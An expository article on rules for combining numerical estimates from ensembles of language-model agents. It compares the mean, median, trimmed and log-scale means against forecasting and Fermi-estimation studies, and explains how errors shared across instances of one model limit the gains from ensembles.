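# Robust aggregation of numerical estimates from ensembles of language-model agents

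## The reports, the rules and three meanings of robust

A language-model agent is a running instance of a language model, a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. Several agents, together called an *ensemble*, can receive the same question. When the question has a numerical answer (the probability that a bill will pass, the number of marbles in a cup, a grade for an essay), each agent returns a number, its *report*. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns the ensemble's N reports into one number. People pooled estimates this way long before computers, for instance in juries and committees, reasoning that errors in opposite directions cancel. Many builders of language-model systems choose the median, the middle report, because they say it is robust. The word has several meanings, and a rule can be robust in one sense but not in another.

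### Who combines reports, and from which agents

Many of the examples come from forecasting. Metaculus, a website on which people and programs predict public events, runs in-house bots that make a single internet search, run one simple prompt five times and submit an aggregate of the five forecasts. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether a company takeover will go through and how many days it will take. The system samples one model five times and takes the median of each estimate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another forecasting system, compares the mean, the trimmed mean and the median of ten forecasts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winning bots of autumn 2025 combined several forecasts.

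Developers also use panels of models to grade text, because human graders cannot keep up with the volume. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) define such a panel in *ROPOLL* as N judges that share a rubric (the written grading instructions) and a parser (the code that extracts scores from each judge's text) but run on different models. By default, these panels take the mean of the judges' scores. A third use is estimating quantities. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked one model how many marbles fit in a cup, drew many answers and took their median.

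The Metaculus bots and the merger system are *homogeneous* ensembles, meaning every agent runs the same trained model, called the base model. The agents' reports differ because a language model picks each next word at random from weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are, and the merger system sets it low, at 0.2. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, describe a homogeneous team with a shared prompt as N samples from one distribution of possible answers, determined by the base model and the prompt.

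A *mixed* ensemble contains more than one base model. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament, three times each, and took the median of all the forecasts on each question. Agents in a mixed ensemble can still share a base model, as they did here, because each model answered repeatedly and two of the twelve were GPT-4 with and without web access. N can also vary from question to question. In this study, 109 of the planned forecasts were missing because a service failed, a model declined to answer or the model behind an interface changed.

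A report is not always the agent's best estimate, even when the agent has no reason to misreport. In the panels that Acharya and colleagues study, the parser scores a refusal or a badly formatted answer as zero, so a zero may be a harsh grade, a refusal or a formatting error. Schoenegger and colleagues coded a bare "Yes" as 99% and a bare "No" as 1%.

### From seven reports to one number

Suppose seven agents estimate the same quantity and report 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 120 and 1000. The last agent may have added an extra zero or confused two units.

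The *mean* is the sum of the reports divided by their number, 1620/7 = 231.4, which is almost twice the highest of the six reports that agree. Each report has a weight of one seventh, so raising the last report by one unit raises the mean by a seventh of a unit. If the last report were 10,000, the mean would be 1517.1.

The *median* is the middle report in sorted order, here the fourth, 105. It would still be 105 if the last report were 10,000. With an even number of reports, the usual convention is to average the two central values, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does.

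A second pair of definitions explains the difference. The mean is the number with the smallest total of *squared* distances to the reports, so a report's effect on the mean grows in proportion to its distance. The median is the number with the smallest total of plain distances. Moving up one unit from 105 brings the three higher reports one unit nearer and leaves the four others one unit farther away, so the total grows by one. This is true whether the top report is 1000 or a million. When each judge returns several scores for a text, Acharya and colleagues treat them as a point and use the geometric median, which has the smallest total of straight-line distances to the judges' points. For a single score, this is the ordinary median.

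The *trimmed mean* lies between the two. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which combines the judgements of several language-model annotators, gives the common method, which is to sort the reports, drop the same fixed share from the top and bottom, and average the rest. Dropping one of the seven reports from each end gives an average of 530/5 = 106, and dropping three from each end leaves only the median. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026), in which a panel of agents supplies the probabilities for a model of causes and effects, drops the top and bottom 10%. Trimming by percentage can have no effect in a small ensemble. Ten per cent of seven is 0.7 of a report, so a program that rounds down will drop nothing and return the ordinary mean, 231.4.

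Acharya and colleagues use "trimmed mean" for a different procedure, which drops the share of reports farthest from the mean, whether high or low, so a reader has to check which procedure a paper means. Both procedures drop 1000 and 90 from the seven reports, because these are the highest and lowest values and also the two farthest from the mean of 231.4. If the 120 were a second 1000, the results would differ. Trimming both ends would drop 90 and one of the 1000s, leaving an average of 282, while trimming by distance would drop both 1000s, leaving an average of 100.

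A *vote* returns the most common answer. The seven reports are all different, so they tie with one vote each. Voting on quantities needs bins, and the choice of bins can decide the result. If the bins are 20 wide and start at 80, the bin from 100 to 119 wins with three votes. If they start at 85 instead, the bins from 85 to 104 and from 105 to 124 tie with three votes each.

For yes/no reports, however, the median and the majority vote are the same rule. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, and four of seven agents answer yes, the ordered reports are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the median, the fourth report, is 1. The mean is 0.57, which is the share of yes answers rather than a yes or no. If the agents report probabilities instead, the median of an odd number of reports is above one half exactly when most agents report a probability above one half.

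The median is also tied to voting when the answers are quantities, though in a different form. The English statistician Francis Galton (1907) argued that a vote on a number must settle on the median, because a majority of voters would reject any other estimate as too high or too low. Among the seven agents here, four would consider 106 too high and four would consider 104 too low.

Ordered grades fall between quantities and yes/no answers, and the three rules can all give different results on them. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) compares a rounded mean, a rounded median and a majority rule on a scale of verbal grades. Its analysis treats them as different estimators, so the detail lost in rounding cannot alone explain the gaps between them. For example, if five agents give the grades 1, 1, 2, 5 and 6, the most frequent grade is 1, the median is 2 and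 the mean is 3.

### What changes with the scale

A mean depends on the scale used for averaging. Fermi questions ask for quantities that people can only estimate, and honest answers may differ by factors of thousands. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore work with the base-10 logarithm of each answer and count errors in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so an estimate with an error of 2 OOM is off by a factor of 100. Their rule is the *geometric mean*, which averages the logarithms and converts the result back. The logarithms of the seven reports average 2.1534, so the geometric mean is 142.4.

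For probabilities the corresponding rule is the *log-odds mean*. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The rule averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the average back to a probability. For example, forecasts of 60%, 70% and 99% have an ordinary mean of 76.3%. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 99, and the geometric mean of those odds is 7.02, which corresponds to a probability of 87.5%. Confident forecasts have more influence under this rule because moving from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, while moving from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so a program needs a convention for it. Peng and colleagues return 0 if at least one forecast is 0 and none is 1, return 1 in the opposite case, and return one half if both occur, so a single agent that reports 0 can determine the aggregate.

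Peng and colleagues present the arithmetic mean and the log-odds mean as instances of one construction, which transforms every report with a function g, averages the transformed values, and applies the inverse of g to that average. The choice of g sets the scale on which the reports are averaged, which affects the result.

| Rule on the seven reports | Raw scale | Logarithmic scale, converted back |
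|---|---|---|
| Mean | 231.4 | 142.4 |
| Trimmed mean, one report off each end | 106 | 105.7 |
| Median | 105 | 105 |

Taking the median on a logarithmic scale and converting back gives the same result as taking it on the raw scale, because the logarithm preserves order. The fourth of seven reports is still the fourth after the transformation. The same holds for any odd number of reports and any increasing transformation, such as log-odds. With an even number, the median is by convention the average of the two central values, so it depends on the scale. If those values are 10 and 1000, the median is 505 on the raw scale and 100 on the logarithmic one. A single refusal that turns seven reports into six can therefore matter more than adding or losing two agents, which keeps the count odd.

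Rules also vary with the form of the answer. To score teams of bots on Metaculus, Wilson and Bash took the median for yes/no questions. For multiple-choice questions they used a normalised median, which takes the median probability of each option and rescales these medians to add up to one. For numeric questions, where each bot submits a probability distribution, they averaged the distributions.

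### Robust against what

The merger system takes the median "for robustness to outliers", and the panel that supplies probabilities for the causal model trims its reports because language models sometimes return hallucinated or extreme values. Here robust means resistant to *wild values*, so a report far from all the others should hardly move the aggregate. Galton observed that removing any one value shifts the median by half a place, whereas in a short series it may shift the mean a great deal. Removing the 1000 from the seven reports moves the median from 105 to 102.5 and the mean from 231.4 to 103.3. The median can still move a long way if the central reports lie far apart. For example, removing the 5 from 5, 10 and 1000 moves it from 10 to 505.

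Robustness against *a minority of bad agents* is a claim about the agents, regardless of how their numbers look. A judge that gives every essay nearly full marks stays within the scale, and its score looks normal on a good essay, but its scores do not track quality, while a reliable agent can occasionally report a number with a zero too many or too few. Acharya and colleagues state the claim using Huber contamination, a model from classical statistics. With some probability α, each judge's score comes from an arbitrary distribution, and otherwise it comes from a distribution centred on the true score. The average of α over the judges must be below one half. A rule that is robust in this sense has bounded error whatever the arbitrary distributions are, even if all the bad reports err in the same direction. The usual measure of this robustness is the breakdown point, the smallest share of reports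 that can move the aggregate arbitrarily far if their values are chosen freely.

Bassett and Persky (1999), in *Robust Voting*, give a political version of this claim. They treat voting rules as statistical estimators and call a rule robust if it is insensitive to departures from majority opinion. This definition doesn't require the dissenters to be faulty, so a rule that discounts three broken agents out of seven also discounts three agents with better information in the same way.

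Robustness can also mean that an agent has *no reason to exaggerate*. This sense applies to agents that have a stake in the aggregate and choose their reports with the rule in mind. Suppose the seventh agent's own estimate is 130 and its instructions are to bring the aggregate as near to 130 as possible. Under the mean, an honest report gives 107.1 and a report of 290 gives 130. Under the median, both reports give 105, and the agent can change the result only by reporting less than 105, which moves it away from 130. Galton complained that the average gives "cranks" voting power "in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*). He had in mind juries that set damages and committees that vote on grants. Economists call a rule strategyproof if no participant can bring the outcome nearer its own preferred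 value by misreporting that value. Kivinen and Tumennasan (2025), in *Robust Median Voter Rules*, use "robust" in a related sense, for voting rules that ensure sincere voting.

None of these meanings of robust covers an error that all the agents share. Suppose the seven agents rely on the same outdated figure, which makes each report 40 higher. The reports agree with one another as well as before, no agent stands out as faulty and none is exaggerating. The mean is now 271.4, the trimmed mean 146 and the median 145. Each is 40 higher because, as Fortuna and Bertalanič put it, all three rules shift with their inputs.

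## What the median costs when errors are independent

The reasoning that errors in opposite directions cancel depends on the agents' errors being *unbiased*, meaning that overestimates and underestimates balance in the long run, and *independent*, meaning that one agent's error doesn't help predict another's. The seven agents with the outdated figure violated both assumptions. When both hold and the agents are equally good, a larger ensemble is more accurate, and simple statistics are enough to calculate how much accuracy the median gives up for its resistance to extreme values.

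### The variance of each rule

Let an agent's error be its report minus the true value, and let σ² be the variance of that error. The error of the mean is the sum of the N errors divided by N. Squaring it gives N squared errors and N(N − 1) products of two different agents' errors, all divided by N². When errors are independent and unbiased, each squared error averages σ² and each product averages zero, so the variance of the mean is Nσ²/N² = σ²/N. The typical error is the square root of this, so the mean of four agents has half the typical error of a single agent, and the mean of a hundred has a tenth.

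In a large ensemble with independent, symmetric errors, the variance of the median is about 1/(4Nf²), where N is the number of reports and f is their probability density at the true value. On average half of the reports fall below the true value, but the share varies by chance, like the share of heads in N coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N). If the share is 0.45, the median lies above the true value, at the point where another 5% of the reports have accumulated. The distance to that point is about 0.05/f, so it is small when reports are dense around the true value and large when they are sparse. In general, the median's error is about the share's deviation from one half divided by f, so its standard deviation is about 1/(2f√N).

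For normally distributed errors, f is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the median's variance is πσ²/(2N), or about 1.57σ²/N. That is about 57% higher than the mean's variance, which makes the median's typical error about 25% higher. A median of 100 such reports is about as accurate as a mean of 64.

The median loses less precision relative to the mean in small ensembles. With normal reports, the median's variance is 1.35 times the mean's for three reports, 1.43 times for five and 1.47 times for seven. The ratio is lower for an even number of reports than for the odd numbers on either side, at 1.19 for four and 1.29 for six, because the median then averages the two middle reports. A fifth agent therefore hardly improves a median of four. The median's variance falls only from 0.298σ² to 0.287σ², while the mean's falls from 0.25σ² to 0.2σ².

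The median can have a lower variance than the mean when large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. The Laplace distribution, a standard example, has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Its density at the centre is about 0.71/σ, so the same formula gives the median a variance of σ²/(2N), half that of the mean. This advantage also shrinks in small ensembles.

| Variance as a multiple of the mean's | Normal errors | Laplace errors |
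|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, 10% off each end, large N | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean, 25% off each end, large N | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Median, large N | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| Median, N = 7 | 1.47 | 0.82 |
| Median, N = 5 | 1.43 | 0.88 |
| Median, N = 3 | 1.35 | 0.96 |

The trimmed mean falls between the mean and the median and is often the better choice. Compared with the mean, dropping 10% of reports from each end adds 6% to the variance when errors are normal. When errors are Laplace, it reduces the variance by half as much as the median does. With five agents and normal errors, dropping the highest and lowest reports raises the variance by about 14%, while using the median raises it by 43%.

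A model's errors may look more like a bell curve with occasional slips than like either textbook distribution. If one report in ten is a slip, drawn from a normal distribution three times as wide as that of the other reports, the mean and the median are equally accurate in a large ensemble. If the slips are ten times as wide, as a misplaced decimal point might make them, the median is more accurate once they exceed about 0.6% of reports, or one in 170. A builder who logs past reports can count the slips and choose between the mean and the median on that basis.

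Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a single wild report among five can move the mean by at most 0.2. The median's protection against outliers is therefore less useful for yes/no forecasts than for estimates of prices or populations.

### Mean and median on yes/no forecasts

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared the rules on 254 yes/no questions from Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. He asked 15 models, without internet access, for the probability that each statement was true. Five were small models run locally, and ten were cloud models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All the questions had already been settled, so the outcomes could have been in a model's training data. Douven therefore set apart the 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than every model's training cutoff. Of these statements, 44 turned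 out true and 50 false.

He scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over the questions. Lower is better. On the 94 clean questions, the arithmetic mean of the 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313 and the median 0.343. The mean also beat the median on the initial set of 208 questions, most of which resolved earlier.

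| Ensemble and questions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 15 models, 94 clean questions | 0.313 | 0.343 |
| 10 cloud models, 94 clean questions | 0.312 | 0.343 |
| 5 local models, 94 clean questions | 0.340 | 0.354 |
| 10 cloud models, initial 208 questions | 0.254 | 0.275 |
| 5 local models, initial 208 questions | 0.345 | 0.368 |

The mean is ahead of the median in all five rows, but the rows share models and questions, so they are not separate confirmations. Douven does not report a test of the difference between the mean and the median. He does compare the mean with a neural network trained on the earlier questions. The network's score was better by 0.049, a gap that was only just significant in one of his tests (p = 0.049). The gap between the mean and the median is smaller, at 0.030, but a paired test might still confirm it, because the two rules tend to err on the same questions,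 which makes a small difference easier to detect. Without such a test, the result favours the mean only weakly.

Both rules did worse than answering 0.5 to everything, which always scores exactly 0.25. The mean also carried almost no information by other measures. It was on the correct side of 0.5 for 51.1% of the statements, and in pairs of one true and one false statement, it was higher for the true one 49.8% of the time.

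When outcomes split evenly and a forecast p is unrelated to them, the expected Brier score is 0.25 + (p − 0.5)², so it gets worse as the forecast moves away from one half. Suppose five agents who know nothing about a question answer 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. Their median, 0.2, has an expected score of 0.34, while their mean, 0.39, has an expected score of 0.262. The mean does better only because averaging forecasts from both sides of one half gives a cautious number. The same effect could explain the gap on these 94 questions. Douven suggests instead that averaging captures more signal than the median when forecasts vary continuously, but the questions offered little signal to capture. The results for his other rules fit the simpler explanation, since the log-odds mean, which gives confident forecasts more influence, did worse than the median.

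### How leaked outcomes flatter a comparison

The mean of all 15 models scored 0.266 on the initial 208 questions and 0.313 on the clean ones. Douven attributes much of the models' apparent skill to outcomes they had seen in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was on the correct side of 0.5 for 70% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and 44% of those that resolved afterwards. When forecasts were combined by the mean, the Brier score of the five local models was 35.8% higher than that of the ten cloud models on the initial questions, but only 8.9% higher on the clean ones. Some of this narrowing could come from the 46 questions that Douven added to enlarge the clean set, but the difference was still only 13.4% on the 48 clean questions from the original collection.

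Older studies that tested models on resolved questions without checking the dates may therefore have measured memory. Leaks can also distort the choice between rules. If eight of 15 models remember an outcome and answer 0.95 while the other seven answer 0.4, the median is 0.95 and the mean 0.69. A researcher would then credit the median with a success that it could not repeat on a new question. In Douven's data the median trailed the mean even on the questions with leaks, so this effect did not determine which rule did better there.

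Schoenegger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about events that had not yet happened. They took questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and queried their twelve models within 48 hours of each question's opening. The median of all the models' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20, significantly better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast (p = 0.026). The median of the human forecasters, 925 of whom took part in the tournament, scored 0.19. With 31 questions, the researchers could rule out only differences between the two crowds larger than 0.081, which is more than the model median's lead over the constant forecast.

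The study showed that a simple ensemble of 2023 models could forecast better than chance, but not that the median was the right way to combine them. As Douven points out, Schoenegger and colleagues used no other rule. GPT-4 alone, at 0.15, also scored better than the median, although 31 questions were too few to establish the differences between most of the models.

### Mean and median on quantities

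The strongest published result for the median on untampered model reports comes from *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B estimated weights from 100 photographs of people and 100 of small objects, and prices from 100 photographs of products on sale at Amazon Canada. For people and objects, the researchers also sampled each model 15 times at each of five temperatures, giving 225 answers per image. They ranked the error of each aggregate among the errors of the individual guesses.

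The median of one answer from each model at temperature 0, the least random setting, beat 68% of individual guesses on average. This figure varied little between the three kinds of image and did not depend on whether the prompt included extra information such as the person's height. Adding answers from higher temperatures did not significantly improve the result, and Talebirad and colleagues conclude that asking different models helps more than asking one model repeatedly. The median also ranked significantly better than the mean in every comparison they could test (p < 0.001).

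However, ranking a median against the reports it summarises favours the median by construction. If the true value lies below the median, every report above the median is farther from the truth, and the reverse holds if the true value lies above. A median is therefore always at least as close to the truth as half of its reports, even if the models know nothing. This applies to the product prices, where each model answered once and the median was compared only with its own three inputs. The 68% is informative only to the extent that it exceeds half.

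Unlike the median, the mean can be farther from the true value than most of the reports. If the true value behind the seven reports in the previous section were 150, the mean of 231.4 would be farther from it than six of them, while the median of 105 would be farther than only two. The mean's squared error never exceeds the average squared error of the reports, but a ranking does not reflect this. Talebirad and colleagues show the size of the median's lead only as a chart of ranks, which shows how often an aggregate was closer than a guess but not by how much.

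There is still good reason to expect the median to beat the plain mean on prices and weights, because guesses cannot fall below zero but can be too high by any amount, which makes them lopsided even without manipulation. Suppose that guesses follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the true price, with a typical error of a factor of two. The expected mean is then 27% above the true price, however many agents take part, while the median of a large ensemble approaches the true price. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, would also remove this bias, and it would be more accurate than the median when errors are bell-shaped on that scale. Talebirad and colleagues compared the median only with the plain mean, so their result does not separate the benefit of the median from the benefit of using a logarithmic scale.

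They assume that the three models' errors are only weakly correlated and have a median of zero, but they measured neither property. They show one photograph for which Qwen's and GPT-4o-mini's estimates were too low and Llama's was too high, and the median was closer to the true weight than any single model's estimate.

### What the forecasting tournaments add

Metaculus's bot tournaments are a much larger source of forecasts about events that had not yet happened, but they provide little evidence about which rule is best. After the spring 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed the prize winners and received 19 replies. Makers whose bots aggregated several forecasts scored 1,799 points more on average than those whose bots did not, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,017 to 2,582. The winning bot had about 6,250 points on the same scale. The survey did not distinguish between taking a mean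 and taking a median.

A year later the relationship had disappeared. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, which covers the early 2026 tournament, reports that bots that aggregated did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.19 with the score, p = 0.236, 41 bots). None of the 33 features Metaculus checked remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and none distinguished using the median from using the mean. Metaculus warns that the sample was small and that prize winners were far more likely to answer the survey. Neither survey was an experiment, so bot makers who aggregated may also have differed in their choice of models or their effort.

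The makers disagree about the median. One respondent in 2025 said that taking the median across models from five companies had worked. Another listed "Median aggregation reduces forecast precision" among the things that had not worked. This second maker also noticed that the models tended to answer in steps of 5% or 10%, which may explain the complaint. The median of five such answers is always one of them, while their mean can fall between the steps.

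Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* also reports how the size of an ensemble affects its accuracy. Metaculus ranked the bots of early 2026 on one set of questions, formed teams from the top of the ranking, and compared each team with ten professional forecasters on 99 other questions. A score of zero means a tie with the professionals. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of more than ten did worse, and scores levelled off from about 50 bots.

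The gain from combining bots is not clearly larger than the noise. In the main analysis, the ten-bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes the score of the best bot alone. Metaculus says it cannot determine from the data which of the small team sizes is best. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus had found that the strongest "team" was a single bot.

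The formula σ²/N, under which more agents always help, does not predict the decline beyond ten bots because it assumes equally good agents, and the teams grew by adding weaker ones. If an ensemble of N agents with variance σ² adds one with variance kσ², the variance of the mean changes from σ²/N to (N + k)σ²/(N + 1)², which is an improvement only if k is less than 2 + 1/N. An eleventh agent therefore makes the mean worse if its variance is more than 2.1 times that of each of the first ten, even when its errors are unbiased and independent of theirs. Metaculus reports only the median for its yes/no questions, so its data do not show whether large teams would have lost more or less accuracy under the mean.

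## Errors shared by every instance of one model

σ²/N assumes that overestimates and underestimates balance on every question. Agents that run the same base model can break this assumption even when they don't influence one another, because they share whatever the model has learned wrongly. Their reports then scatter around a wrong value, and adding agents brings the average closer to that value.

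### Three parts of an error

Fortuna and Bertalanič measure errors in OOM, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. They split the error of agent k on question j into three parts:

e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

The first part, μ, is the model's *overall bias*, its average error across all questions. The second, c_j, is the model's average error on question j minus μ. The third, u_jk, is the *residual*, the rest of that one agent's error. Suppose a model's estimates average 0.2 OOM too high over a large set of questions and 1.0 OOM too high for the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Then μ is 0.2 and c_j is 0.8 for the piano question. An agent whose estimate is 1.1 OOM too high has a residual of 0.1. The *shared error* on the question, common to every agent running the model, is μ + c_j, here 1.0 OOM.

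The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all shift with their inputs, as the example of the outdated figure showed on the raw scale. If s is the shared error and g is any such rule, one line proves that s passes through unchanged:

g(s + u₁, …, s + u_N) = s + g(u₁, …, u_N)

An aggregation rule acts only on the residuals, the parts of the agents' errors that are not shared. If five agents share an error of 1.0 in log10 units and have residuals of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.5, their mean error is 1.06, and the median and trimmed mean errors are both 1.0. All three aggregates are about ten times too high.

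### The effective number of agents

How much an ensemble gains depends on the relative size of the two parts that vary. Let A be the variance of c_j across questions, and let B be the variance of the residuals on a single question, averaged over questions. The *intraclass correlation* is the shared part's portion of the total:

ρ = A / (A + B)

ρ is the correlation between the errors of two agents answering the same randomly chosen question. When ρ is 0, the model's average error is the same on every question and the agents differ only by chance. When ρ is 1, all agents give the same answer to any given question.

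Averaging N reports leaves A as it was and divides B by N, so the variance of the average is A + B/N. If the errors were wholly independent, it would be (A + B)/N. The *effective number of agents*, N_eff, is the number of independent agents that would do as well as the actual ensemble. Setting (A + B)/N_eff equal to A + B/N and solving gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

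| ρ | 5 agents | 30 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it to correct for interviewing several members of one household, who tend to answer alike. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derive it for repeated attempts by a language model at problems with right and wrong answers. They calculate that with ρ = 0.1, the tenth attempt adds about a quarter of an independent attempt and the hundredth adds 0.008.

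The formula leaves out μ, the model's overall bias. Averaging cannot reduce μ either, so a model with an overall bias gains even less than N_eff suggests. The formula also assumes that the residuals are independent. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which concerns models that predict people's opinions, drops that assumption. It divides the squared error of an average of m samples into three terms: the square of the model's average error on the question, γV, and V(1 − γ)/m, where V is the variance of the residuals and γ is the correlation between them. Only the last term shrinks as m grows. γ could be positive if the agents in a team shared something besides the model, such as a badly worded prompt.

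The builder of an ensemble can calculate how much taking the plain mean reduces squared error without knowing the true value. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994: the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the reports minus the average squared distance of the reports from their mean. Reports of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 have an average squared distance of 50 from their mean, so averaging them reduces the squared error by 50 whatever the true value is. The squared error falls from 54 to 4 if the true value is 102, and from 810,050 to 810,000 if it is 1000.

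### Thirty agents on 529 Fermi questions

To measure the shared error, Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and 11 had fewer than 15 billion. The questions came from realFP, a public collection of Fermi problems, 529 of which have a positive numerical answer. The middle half of the true values lie between about 60 and 40,000,000, but the full range is 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰.

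The agents worked in homogeneous teams of 2 to 30. Team members received the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.4, and answered without seeing one another's estimates. Over three runs, most models answered each question about 350 times. The researchers combined each team's estimates with the geometric mean. Some errors were enormous, up to 142 orders of magnitude, so they capped the size of each error at 5 orders of magnitude before averaging over questions.

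The individual agents were poor estimators. Depending on the model, an agent came within half an order of magnitude of the truth on 12% to 34% of the questions and missed by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%. Agents running the same model shared most of that error. Across the 15 models, ρ ranged from 0.79 to 0.99, with a median of 0.906. At the median, thirty agents are equivalent to 1.10 independent agents. For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two largest models, ρ was 0.986, and thirty agents did no better than one.

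Teams of thirty reduced the capped error of a single agent by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. The researchers also simulated teams of thirty agents that were unbiased on every question, by keeping the size of each error but giving it a random sign. These teams reduced the error by 74% to 79%. For gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model, the average error was 1.693 OOM for one agent, 1.602 for a real team of thirty, and 0.407 for a simulated unbiased team.

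Averaging estimates from agents that run the same model can gain almost nothing, even when their errors pass a test for independence on each question, because those errors are not centred on zero. Once the question and the run were fixed, the correlation between two teammates' residuals was between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the model. Real teams also performed almost exactly like teams assembled by drawing at random from all the model's answers to a question, with a median difference of 0.005 orders of magnitude. Bay and Yearick likewise measured almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem.

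The gain of 1.7% is smaller than an effective number of 1.10 might suggest, because N_eff is based on squared errors and the 1.7% on absolute errors. If all thirty estimates are too high, the error of their geometric mean in OOM equals the average of their errors, so the team gains nothing by this measure. It gains only on questions where some estimates are too low and others too high, and these are rare when the shared error is several times larger than the residuals.

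In a separate experiment with four of the models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 widened the typical spread within a team of ten from 0.10 to 0.44 OOM but changed the team's error by only −0.005 OOM (95% confidence interval −0.024 to +0.013). Extra randomness increases B, which lowers ρ and raises the effective number without making the team more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore do not accept a lower ρ alone as evidence of useful diversity.

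Changing what all the agents had in common reduced error more than adding agents did. Partway through the main experiment, the researchers replaced the original prompt with one that told agents to break the quantity into factors and track units and powers of ten. Among the six models that ran both versions, the new prompt lowered a single agent's error from 2.53 to 2.34 OOM, or about 8%, more than any model gained from 29 additional agents. In a small test on one 7-billion-parameter model and 150 questions, skipping one of the model's 28 layers for every agent cut the team's error by about 11%, though the researchers regard this as a lead to follow up rather than an established effect. Three rounds of debate between the agents left A unchanged, and a correction fitted to solved questions removed μ but not c_j.

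Some of the measured shared error may come from mistakes in the answer key. The researchers flagged 29 of the 529 questions because the models agreed with one another and differed from the official answer by at least 1.5 OOM. They could check four of these independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing the flagged questions lowered the median error only from 1.86 to 1.78 OOM, so mistakes in the answer key account for a small part of that error.

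The study did not include frontier, closed or reasoning models. The researchers disabled the models' extended reasoning and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so the results do not show how much of the shared error a model could remove by working longer. ρ also depends on the set of questions. It was 0.887 on 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and 0.763 on the 15 questions about filling containers that Chuang and colleagues had written. On those 15, gpt-oss-20b had a ρ of only 0.19, so thirty agents were equivalent to 4.5 independent agents and cut the error by 21.7%, while the median model cut it by 2.1%. A builder cannot assume that ρ will be 0.906 for another model or another kind of question without measuring it.

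### When the median escapes the shared error

Fortuna and Bertalanič go beyond the pass-through result by claiming that μ² + A is a floor on the expected squared error of every rule whose output shifts by the same amount as its inputs. The mean of N independent draws has an expected squared error of μ² + A + B/N. For the mean, the floor follows from their definition of the shared error as the model's mean error on the question, because the residuals then average zero and their mean tends to zero as agents are added.

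The middle residual, however, need not be zero. Suppose the true value is 100, and a model answers 100 in 70% of its draws and 1000 in the other 30%, perhaps because it sometimes confuses two units. The errors are 0 and 1 OOM, so the mean error, which is the shared error, is 0.3. The residuals are −0.3 for the correct answers and +0.7 for the wrong ones. The shared error still passes through the median unchanged, but with many agents the middle residual is −0.3, which cancels it and leaves the median with an error of 0. The geometric mean of many draws approaches 10^2.3, about 200.

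| Agents | Chance that the median is 100 | Expected squared error, median | Expected squared error, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.163 | 0.132 |
| 7 | 87% | 0.126 | 0.120 |
| 11 | 92% | 0.078 | 0.109 |
| 15 | 95% | 0.050 | 0.104 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 | 0.090 |

The supposed floor on squared error for this question is 0.3², or 0.09, but the median's error falls below that with 11 or more agents. With five or seven agents, the usual size of such ensembles, the geometric mean has a lower squared error than the median, because a small sample too often contains a majority of wrong answers.

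If the model instead answers 1000 in 70% of its draws and the correct 100 in 30%, the same mechanism makes the median less accurate. A single agent is right 30% of the time, the median of five agents 16%, and the median of fifteen 5%, with the probability approaching zero as more agents are added. The median's expected squared error on the log10 scale rises from 0.7 towards 1, while that of the geometric mean falls from 0.7 towards 0.49.

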